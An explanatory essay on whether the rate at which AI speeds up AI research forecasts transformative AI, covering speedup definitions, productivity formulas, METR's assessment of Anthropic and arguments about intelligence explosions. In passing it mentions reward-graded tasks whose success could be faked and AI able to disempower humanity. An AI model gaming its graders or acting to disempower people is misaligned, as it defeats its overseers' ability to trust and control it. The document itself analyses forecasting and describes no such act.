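# AI research speedup as an indicator of transformative AI

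## What the indicator is meant to forecast

AI research speedup is the factor by which AI accelerates the development of better AI. A company with a speedup of 2 makes as much progress in six months as it would make in a year without AI's help. Some forecasters think the speedup is a better predictor of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) than computing power, general benchmarks or gross domestic product. They argue that the speedup helps cause transformative AI, because better AI makes research faster and faster research brings better AI sooner.

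*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report drafted by language models and directed and checked by researchers, calls the degree to which AI accelerates AI research "the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains". This claim is narrower than the one above, since it concerns jumps in what AI can do. The report also puts more weight on several imperfect signals together than on any single metric. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, comes closer to the full claim in an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*. She calls observed productivity the ultimate real-world measure and most wants to observe it inside the leading AI companies.

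### What counts as transformative

The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which an AI system can satisfy in any of three ways:

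- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

AI could be transformative without having every human ability. A system that only read papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough.

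The intended change is very large. Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the size of the change, perhaps because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". Its note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change in them after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. Usage still varies. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* observes that some writers use the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for something on the scale of the industrial revolution. An indicator that gives good warning of the smaller kind of change may be useless for forecasting the larger kind.

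The wording of the definition also determines what can serve as a forecast. Many forecasters turn the definition into a number, often a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. GDP is then the outcome itself, so a jump in GDP marks the arrival of transformative AI and comes too late to give advance notice. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, instead defined it as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. That definition also isn't met until someone deploys the systems. Karnofsky's second condition requires only that systems *could* do the work, so a company could meet it in its own data centre without any change in national statistics.

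Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that these definitions combine: when a capability exists somewhere, when products and workflows adopt it, and when society measurably changes. The gaps between them can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electricity did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the gaps may be shorter for AI. Still, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. That 69-year gap comes partly from how the survey framed its questions and partly from the extra time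 that deployment takes.

If transformative AI means a changed economy and society, a forecast from research speedup depends on two steps. Faster research must lead to much more capable AI, and that AI must change the world outside the companies that build it. The second step gets less attention, and experts disagree about it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some participants found it self-evident that an AI able to automate AI research would succeed at most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each new field, or slow trial and error in the physical world, as in chemistry. If the second group is right, there could be a considerable lag between an automated AI laboratory and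 a transformed economy.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify business-cycle statistics by whether they change direction before, with or after the economy. Building permits are a leading indicator. They tend to fall before a recession because builders apply for them well before starting work. Industrial production is a coincident indicator because it falls along with the economy. The average length of unemployment is a lagging indicator because it keeps rising after a recovery has begun.

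The same measure can be a leading indicator of one event and a trailing indicator of another. This roughly explains an apparent conflict over research speedup. Toner and colleagues class information about how AI companies use AI in their own research as a trailing indicator, and benchmarks as a potentially leading one, because a model has an ability before anyone puts it to use. Sarma and colleagues call the acceleration of research a leading indicator. At their workshop, Toner and colleagues were looking for signs that AI research was becoming automated, which a company's records can show only once it is happening. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues were looking for signs of the rapid gains that might come afterwards.

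Forecasters also sort measures into inputs, outputs and impacts. The inputs are compute (the computing power that goes into AI), money and researchers. The output is what the resulting models can do, which benchmarks try to measure. The impacts include growth, wages, employment and company revenue. Inputs appeal to regulators because outsiders can observe a stock of chips more easily than what a model can do, but Sarma and colleagues consider input thresholds crude. The same amount of compute can produce models of quite different ability, companies often keep the figures private, and a company that faces a threshold has a reason to stay just under it.

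When an AI model becomes able to write the code for an experiment or find out why a training run crashed, researchers can give it that work, and its labour then helps develop the next model. A benchmark score records only what a model can do, whereas research speedup reflects how its abilities affect the development of more capable models.

Compute and money also cause better AI, so the case for this indicator can't rest on causation alone. AI also feeds back into its own development by routes other than research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that revenue from AI products pays for more compute, so an impact can also become an input. That route depends on customers, investors and chip factories, while the research route can stay inside one company, where a new model may be helping to develop its successor before the public has seen it.

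### How a company builds a frontier model

What AI could speed up depends on the steps involved in building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Engineers first collect huge amounts of text, code and images and filter out what is useless or harmful. During pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. Repeating this over trillions of fragments produces a model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful. A large run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. People prepare it carefully and watch it for failures, but while it runs it mostly uses compute.

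Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts require a great deal of compute, and people must spend time building tasks and graders that make success hard to fake. Staff then evaluate what the model can do and whether it is safe to release, and the weaknesses they find become the next round's research problems.

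All these steps depend on a much larger body of experiments, most of which the public never hears about. A researcher with an idea for a better training method tries it on a small model first, to avoid finding out on the largest run that it fails. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes this as painstaking, iterative work in which staff adjust settings, run thousands of tests, compare outputs and look for ways to get more out of the same hardware. The experiments use research compute, which is distinct from the training compute used for the final model.

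Toner and colleagues divide the people who do AI research into two jobs, which overlap in practice. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs, build simulated environments and assemble datasets. Companies first used AI for the engineering work. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. Companies were already using language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, work that would once have needed human judgment.

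Faster coding does not by itself shorten an experiment's running time. An engineer who gets working code in an hour instead of two days still has to wait for the same chips to finish the same run. But labour can also reduce the compute that research needs. Engineers look for efficiency gains, and a program that runs twice as fast lets the existing chips complete twice as many runs. A scientist who is better at judging which experiments are worth running also wastes less compute.

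Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out how the pieces combine. Better methods act as "compute multipliers": a method that reaches the old result with a third of the computing power has a multiplier of 3. A model's overall capability then depends on its effective compute:

effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

A company that finds a multiplier of 3 and uses ten times the training compute increases its effective compute thirtyfold. Finding the multiplier takes both researchers' labour and research compute. AI assistance mainly makes researchers more productive, rather than adding research or training compute, so their productivity has to much more than double before capabilities advance twice as fast.

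### What "decisive" would require

To be the decisive indicator, research speedup would have to give earlier warning than other indicators, raise few false alarms, and be measurable in practice.

Research speedup could plausibly give earlier warning than benchmark scores or GDP. Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, as Mogensen and Stockton note, so a company could hold back a much stronger system while using it to build the next one. GDP would register the change later still. Toner and colleagues take seriously the possibility that research could accelerate enormously inside companies with few visible effects outside until the resulting systems are put to use. Measuring the research itself would reveal this, provided that someone outside the company saw the results. The warning might still be short, because the hardest research tasks to automate are probably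 setting direction and choosing priorities, and Toner and colleagues warn that evidence of progress on them may appear only shortly before full automation.

False alarms are a harder problem. The workshop described several ways events could unfold once AI began to speed up research. The gains might compound into an explosion of capability, or they might fizzle because each further advance requires more than the last one contributed. Tasks that AI cannot do might hold back progress, or researchers might keep discovering new kinds of work that only people can do. All of these are compatible with a real and rising speedup in the early years, but only the first is the runaway that alarms people. Toner and colleagues add that both optimists and sceptics about rapid progress can explain away unwelcome evidence. For example, sceptics may see a bottleneck as a lasting barrier, while optimists may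 see it as a missing software tool.

Transformative AI has never happened, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for any of its proposed indicators, as economists can by counting how often a fall in building permits was not followed by a recession. An indicator can also fail to signal transformative AI that does arrive. If surveillance or autonomous weapons transformed society in the way Karnofsky's third condition allows, that might happen without any remarkable speedup in AI research.

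Measurement may be the weakest point. Research speedup compares a company's progress with what the same staff and chips would achieve without AI, which nobody can observe. An outsider with good access can observe whether progress has sped up, but extra compute could also explain that. Asking the staff is the obvious alternative, but METR (2026), in its review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, found that a survey of model use there provided little evidence about the level of risk, for reasons including the sample size, the framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Access is also a problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment concluded, in Cotra's summary, that progress there was running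 at about twice the previous year's pace and that AI was probably the main reason it was still running at that pace.

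## Four quantities called speedup

News reports on METR's assessment of Anthropic give two speedup figures. In informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated their own gain at around twelvefold, while benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. News outlets also described the twelvefold figure differently. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that staff could work up to 12 times faster, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that they felt around 12 times as productive. Someone who does a few tasks 12 times faster may be much less than 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence and warned that an individual's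 gain is not the same as a company-wide acceleration.

Four quantities need separate names.

- Task speedup is how many times faster a person finishes one kind of task with AI than without it. An engineer who fixes a bug in one hour instead of five has a task speedup of 5 for that kind of bug. The number can be below 1. As METR (2026) recalls in an update on its trials, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% in early 2025.
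- Researcher uplift is how many times more research output a researcher produces with AI, over the whole job and with compute unchanged. The whole job includes reading, meetings and deciding what to try. Output here means the work a researcher supplies, such as code, designs and analyses. It does not mean the progress that follows once the experiments have run.
- Research speedup is how many times faster AI progress runs because AI helps with the research, compared with the same company without that help. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, uses a version of this. Its "AI R&D progress multiplier" compares the pace of algorithmic progress with AI to the pace humans would manage alone.
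- Acceleration is an observed rise in the rate of AI progress over an earlier period, whatever its cause. METR's 1.9 is an acceleration.

For a forecasting exercise, METR (2025) defined a "3X acceleration" as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did over an earlier six-year period. Even with this precise definition, some of the forecasters seem to have understood the question differently.

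A randomised trial can measure task speedup, and a record of benchmark scores can show an acceleration. Researcher uplift and research speedup have to be estimated.

Automation share is separate from all of these quantities. It is the part of AI research work that AI systems do, by a stated measure such as lines of code or tasks led. A 90% share doesn't necessarily mean that people get ten times as much done. If AI writes 90% of a team's code and checking that code takes as long as writing it once did, the team is no faster. Ryan Greenblatt warns in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026) that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than staff who work ten times faster, depending on how one counts the work. In the economic model in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a laboratory hands a task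 to a machine once the machine does it at least as cheaply as a person, so the share can jump while output barely changes.

### From a faster task to faster research

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and AI makes coding 5 times faster but helps with nothing else. The researcher uplift depends on whether extra code can replace other work.

If research needs code and other work in a fixed mix, it can't. Ten hours of the old work consisted of five hours of coding and five of everything else. The coding now takes one hour, so the same work takes six hours:

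researcher uplift = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67

Even instantaneous coding would only double output, because the other five hours remain. The returns also shrink as coding gets faster. Jones shows that the immediate gain in progress from slightly better AI is proportional to the share of research spending that goes to machines, and that this share falls as AI improves at a fixed set of tasks. Similarly, coding has fallen from half of the researcher's time to a sixth, so making it another 10% faster now adds less than 2% to output.

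Researchers may, however, be able to change the mix. When code is cheap, a researcher can run three analyses instead of thinking for a long time about which one to run. Economists often represent this kind of flexibility with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power equal to its share. In that case the researcher goes on spending half the time on code and produces five times as much of it, with the same amount of other work as before:

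researcher uplift = 5^0.5 × 1^0.5 = √5 = 2.24

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, gives a formula that covers both cases. Here β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g is the task speedup for coding, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a number that expresses how easily one kind of work can replace the other:

researcher uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives the fixed mix, and letting it approach 1 gives Cobb-Douglas. Kwa thinks the fixed mix is wrong for Anthropic because it would allow code output to double at most, and the company reports an eightfold rise. His argument assumes that the new code is comparable to the old, which some of his colleagues at METR doubt.

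The next step is from researcher uplift to research speedup, and here compute comes in. Greenblatt uses another Cobb-Douglas function:

research speedup = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the factor by which AI multiplies the researchers' work, and compute is the factor by which research compute increases. Greenblatt assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the pace, so the exponents add up to 1. He chose their values by judgment and finds 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.7, somewhat plausible too. He is unsure whether labour and compute can replace each other as readily as the formula implies, and he offers the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. It describes the pace at one moment and does not account for discoveries becoming harder to make.

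With compute unchanged, the researcher uplift of 1.67 becomes a research speedup of 1.32, and the uplift of 2.24 becomes 1.56.

These speedups apply only to software progress, which the research institute Epoch AI calls growth in the compute multiplier. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to growth in training compute, which AI assistance leaves unchanged. He therefore multiplies the software speedup by 2/3 and adds 1/3 to get the speedup in overall AI progress. The table shows each step from the fivefold coding speedup to overall AI progress, for four values of σ.

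| How easily extra code replaces other work | Researcher uplift | Research speedup (software progress) | Research speedup (all AI progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0, fixed mix) | 1.67 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.91 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Moderately (σ = 1, Cobb-Douglas) | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.37 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 3.00 | 1.83 | 1.55 |

On these assumptions, making half of a researcher's job five times faster makes overall AI progress 20% to 50% faster. Skipping the intermediate steps produces a much higher forecast. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users on its staff reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The LessWrong user wunan tentatively read this as a twofold to threefold speedup of the company's research. Even if the heavy users judged their own uplift correctly and everyone else at Anthropic gained as much, Greenblatt's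 formula would give a speedup of only 1.46 to 1.83 for software progress and 1.31 to 1.55 for all AI progress.

### Greenblatt's thought experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, and reported that its staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold. Greenblatt complained that nobody outside the company could tell what this meant, and proposed a precise measure called "serial labor acceleration". An AI provides a serial labor acceleration of 4 if the company would be indifferent between keeping it and replacing it with technical staff who do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. The staff would have to be this fast at everything they do, including meetings, thinking and writing.

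This is researcher uplift stated as a trade. It covers the whole job, and because the company is asked about usefulness, quick work of little value counts for little. The word "serial" distinguishes it from a trade in which the company gets four times as many staff at ordinary speed. Greenblatt considers the extra people much less useful than the extra speed. One reason is that when each experiment depends on the last result, a larger team can't start the tenth before someone has understood the ninth. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, offers sceptics a similar comparison. It argues that anyone who expects a laboratory with fewer researchers and less time to make much less progress on the same compute should also expect a large force of fast automated researchers to make much more.

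Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the fourfold figure was true in this sense. His rough guess was 1.55 overall and 1.75 for engineering work alone. If he came to believe the fourfold figure, his median forecast would drop from 4 years to about 1.3 for AI that can take over a company's coding, and from 5 years to about 2.5 for AI that matches human researchers at AI research. By his formula, software progress would then run about 2.15 times as fast and all AI progress 1.75 times as fast.

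Greenblatt writes that he would shorten his forecasts mainly because such an uplift would mean AI was already more capable than he had realised. The faster pace accounts for little of this change. For him, the indicator is therefore chiefly useful as evidence of how capable AI already is, rather than for predicting how fast the feedback loop will improve it.

His choice of exponents strongly affects the result. With an exponent of 0.3 on labour, a fourfold uplift would make all AI progress 1.34 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.7, it would make progress 2.09 times as fast. Anthropic treats a doubling of its overall pace as the mark of dramatic acceleration, so the same uplift could leave the company far short of that mark or just past it.

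People also disagree about the uplift needed for a doubling, partly because they mean different things by "doubling". Anthropic estimated roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if it meant the fourfold figure. Greenblatt's estimate is about 5.3, and Kwa, using Greenblatt's formula, gets 3.52. The last two differ only because Kwa calculates a doubling of software progress, while Greenblatt calculates a doubling of all AI progress, a third of which AI assistance leaves unchanged. Greenblatt's version better fits Anthropic's wording, "overall pace of our AI progress".

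### Work nobody would have done without AI

People with access to AI do some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken much longer without AI, but it isn't very important to the project, so the large task speedup adds little to researcher uplift.

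METR points out that a question about time saved can refer to the tasks people would have done without AI or to the tasks they do now that they have it. The researcher in the Cobb-Douglas example spends five of her ten hours on code. Without AI, that code would take 25 hours and her other work 5, for a total of 30, so she can truthfully say that AI makes her 3 times faster. On her old mix of tasks, her speedup is 1.67. Her researcher uplift of 2.24 lies between the two. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys had their current tasks in mind, which would push their answers up. In METR's own survey, the median answer was 3 for speed but only 1.4 to 2 for the value of the work, depending on the wording.

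Low-value work still has some value, however. Kwa mentions a tool that his colleagues might build to show how a project's tasks depend on one another. Suppose AI makes building it 25 times faster, and a researcher chooses to spend an hour on it. If she uses her time sensibly, that hour must be worth at least as much as an hour of the coding she would otherwise do by hand. Each of the 25 hours the work would have taken without AI is then worth at least a twenty-fifth of an ordinary hour. The argument fails if people build such things for fun, which Kwa accepts they sometimes do.

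The opposite problem arises when AI does valuable work that people could never have done. A commenter raised it on an earlier post by Greenblatt, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. Companies train reasoning models partly by having other AI models generate data and grade answers. Without those models, staff might never have got the method to work, even at double speed. By that measure, fairly weak AI had already more than doubled research labour, which is clearly not what Greenblatt intended. He replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or would typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The commenter then pointed out that this definition could leave out important work. An AI that mass-produced training environments might set off very rapid progress but barely count, because staff would never have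 built so many by hand. Research speedup would include that contribution, since it covers the company's progress and not just its employees' work, but an estimate converted from researcher uplift will miss it.

### A baseline that already includes AI

Each of these figures compares the present with a different baseline. Greenblatt's earlier post used the AI systems that were public in January 2023. His April 2026 thought experiment allowed either no AI or only the systems of 2020. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with the company's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when staff could already use AI for some of their work.

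If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 during that earlier period, and AI alone then caused a further 1.9-fold rise, the acceleration is 1.9 but the research speedup is 1.2 × 1.9, or about 2.3. An unusual baseline can also make the acceleration overstate AI's effect. Infobae reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been abnormally slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

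This complicates comparisons with published scenarios. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's finding to mean that events are several months ahead of AI 2027. But METR measured the whole rise in benchmark scores against a period with some AI, while AI 2027's multiplier measures algorithmic progress against humans working without AI. The two figures may well support the same conclusion despite this difference.

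### Faster progress from more staff, compute or new methods

If a company doubles its research compute and its use of AI stays the same, research becomes 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. This is an acceleration without any research speedup. Doubling the staff would multiply the speed by at most 1.46, and probably less, since extra people help less than extra speed. Kwa considers a case with both causes, in which a company's compute grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.52. Its research would run 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help would account for a factor of only 2 and the extra compute for a factor of 2.55.

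A new method can have the same effect. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. The acceleration came while companies were using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute to answer each question, neither of which requires AI to have done any more of the research.

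METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR, with a great deal of uncertainty, attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

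A research speedup can also occur without any acceleration. If new ideas become harder to find, or the supply of chips grows more slowly, AI's help may only keep progress at its old pace. The benchmark trend would then look ordinary, even though the company's research would slow sharply without AI.

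## The argument that research speedup comes first

The case for watching research speedup rests on the old idea that machines could help design better machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In his version, the process starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at all intellectual work, so forecasters have nothing to measure beforehand.

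In Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, AI starts speeding up research much earlier. Ajeya Cotra's older "Bio Anchors" report had assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, made the rate depend on research spending and on how many research tasks AI had taken over. He guessed that by the time AI could readily do a fifth of the world economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 on conservative assumptions and 1.8 on somewhat aggressive ones. In his simulations, AI's help cut the time from that point to AI that could do all cognitive tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

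Cotra described the same feedback loop in a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, as did AI 2027 in 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written most of the explanation of the model in Davidson's post. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had reviewed the model in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, where he compared the progress it forecasts to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but too steep to ski.

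Cotra has since extended the argument beyond research. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she expects two fields to "set the pace for all the rest": AI research and AI production, meaning the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She expects research to go first. Her earliest milestone is when AI could make any progress at all with no people involved, and she would not be totally shocked if AI research had already passed it. She guesses that a couple of years after that, removing the AI would slow research more than removing all the people, and that within another year the people would only get in the way.

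Together these texts amount to an argument with five premises:

1. AI progress depends on research effort.
2. AI can supply a growing part of that effort.
3. AI companies automate their own research before most of the economy automates its work.
4. The added research makes better AI arrive sooner.
5. People can observe the speedup before transformative effects arrive.

### Research effort and who supplies it

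A sceptic about the first premise can say that AI improves mainly because companies buy more chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett come close to this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect progress to come mostly from more computing infrastructure, not from purely cognitive research. Among the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. They read this as a sign that experiments matter, but admit it doesn't show how much progress researchers could make without more experiments.

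*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same answer as Greenblatt and Lifland, that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if researchers were ten times fewer or slower. Its co-authors include Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a good argument that researchers matter, but it only partly supports the first premise. A restaurant that loses nine of its ten cooks will serve far fewer meals, but a hundred cooks at the same stoves won't serve ten times as many. The premise survives this objection because it claims only that extra effort helps to some extent.

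The second premise has more direct evidence. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reports that the tasks AI can do have grown from ones that take a person about 30 seconds, with GPT-3.5 in 2022, to ones that take a person about 12 hours, with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. He adds that many of an AI researcher's tasks would take a person only a few hours.

According to Toner and colleagues, some people suspect that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress through them only brings AI sooner to the next obstacle. Cotra thinks that if teams of AI agents replaced everyone at an AI company today, the agents would probably get stuck and research would halt within weeks. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, and they concede that nobody has data on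 which tasks will stay hard. But AI's share of research can keep growing for years without AI doing all of it, and each new generation of models has so far taken on work that the last one couldn't do.

### Why AI research might come first

Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate their own research before most other work. Most of this research is digital, and much of it has clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also use these research workflows every day, so they have the best data on them and the most expertise in them.

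Davidson also expects regulation to constrain AI research less than other work, and companies to favour using their AI for research, so AI's effect on research should keep close to what AI can do. In the rest of the economy, he expects use to lag further behind capability. His rough guess is that it will take three years to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, but ten years for AI's actual use to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided that the AI does what people intend.

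Erdil and Barnett reject the view that research speedup comes first. Their article covers all kinds of research and development, and begins with how little they contribute to economic growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth between 1988 and 2022, when labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett double the research figure to allow for public research, which makes it about a fifth of labour productivity growth. About half of that growth came from giving each worker more machinery and other capital. The US also spends roughly 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI that can replace workers could bring in far more revenue outside research.

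Erdil and Barnett also argue that research takes much more than reasoning. A US occupational database lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, the first of which is following safety procedures with toxic materials. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks, but only one of the five most important. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again much of the work needed physical presence or complex use of a computer. They argue that an AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, and that businesses would have automated many routine jobs before such an AI existed. They therefore expect the years before transformative AI to be "diffuse and salient", with automation spread across the economy and obvious to everyone. For forecasters, they conclude, ordinary work abilities will probably be more important to track than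 performance on research tasks.

Much of the first argument is about value rather than order. In comments beneath a repost of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the two authors restated the thesis as the claim that automating research alone would raise output by significantly less than automating labour broadly. That could be true even if AI research were automated first. Similarly, economists use building permits to forecast recessions even though a permit adds almost nothing to national output.

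The argument about abilities is relevant to which comes first, but medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who don't handle toxic samples. Both jobs do require managing long projects, working with colleagues and using ordinary software. But Erdil and Barnett's conclusion is about fully automating a research job, whereas a speedup begins with partial automation. Partial automation has advanced quickly since they wrote. By September 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan and colleagues.

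A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives economic reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. If the first AI workers are expensive to run, employers will use them where human salaries are highest, and AI researchers are very well paid. Extra intelligence may also be worth more in research than in most jobs, since a much brighter researcher can be many times as productive as her average colleague. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea makes up for many bad ones. In AI research, however, identifying the bad ideas still takes compute.

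The same post argues that automating research could matter more even if broad automation produced more growth. A country that automated research on AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons would gain more power than one that automated its service industries, and rivalry might push governments to automate that research first. The author defers in part to the Epoch researchers' greater expertise but still thinks automated AI research will more likely than not be "the main game".

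This reflects a disagreement about what AI companies want. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that every serious competitor is trying to automate AI research and has no reason yet to automate anything else, except to raise capital or earn money. That exception is large, and Erdil and Barnett expect ordinary office work to be more profitable to automate than AI research for the foreseeable future. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a startup founder says that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue to do so.

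An AI company can both sell coding agents to customers and use them in its own research. This suggests that AI research will be automated early, though perhaps not much earlier than the rest of the software industry. The third premise is therefore most convincing in a modest form. AI companies are automating large parts of their own research before most of the economy has changed much, but they may not automate the last parts until AI has taken over much other office work.

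### From faster research to a visible warning

Extra research could still fail to bring better AI much sooner. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of them. But if these AI researchers need to run experiments as well as generate ideas, they will run short of compute. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Erdil and Barnett calculate that a similar value in AI research would end a software-only feedback loop before efficiency had improved tenfold. They add that decades of better programming tools have not led to explosive scientific progress. A commenter on the forum reply objects that AI became very good at coding only recently and that organisations have hardly begun to adapt to it.

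Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research itself. In any case, their calculation concerns a loop that sustains itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, such a loop requires that doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. The fourth premise doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, because a loop that dies out after a fivefold gain in efficiency still delivers that gain early.

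A company's own researchers would notice the speedup, but outsiders might not see it in time. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and only four expected a public release. Many mentioned the risk of helping competitors. Others mentioned scarce compute, and one suggested that $100,000 of it might do research worth $1 million in salaries. The sample is small and partly self-selected, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. Mogensen and Stockton recount that in AI 2027, the leading company similarly keeps its most advanced models secret and releases products only slightly better than its competitors'.

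The public might not notice AI research speeding up, even if it happened openly. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball imagines a bystander who sees one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference is huge to the drivers, but both cars just look very fast to the bystander.

Secrecy is a serious problem for the fifth premise, but it may be a worse one for rival indicators. In 2023 Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity, though he called this estimate especially shaky. In that case, economic statistics would give little warning, and the most useful evidence would come from inside AI companies. In Erdil and Barnett's scenario, by contrast, waves of job losses would give everyone years of warning. Research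 speedup might still rise before the explosive growth they expect, but it would be one sign among many and far from the easiest to see.

### Three test cases

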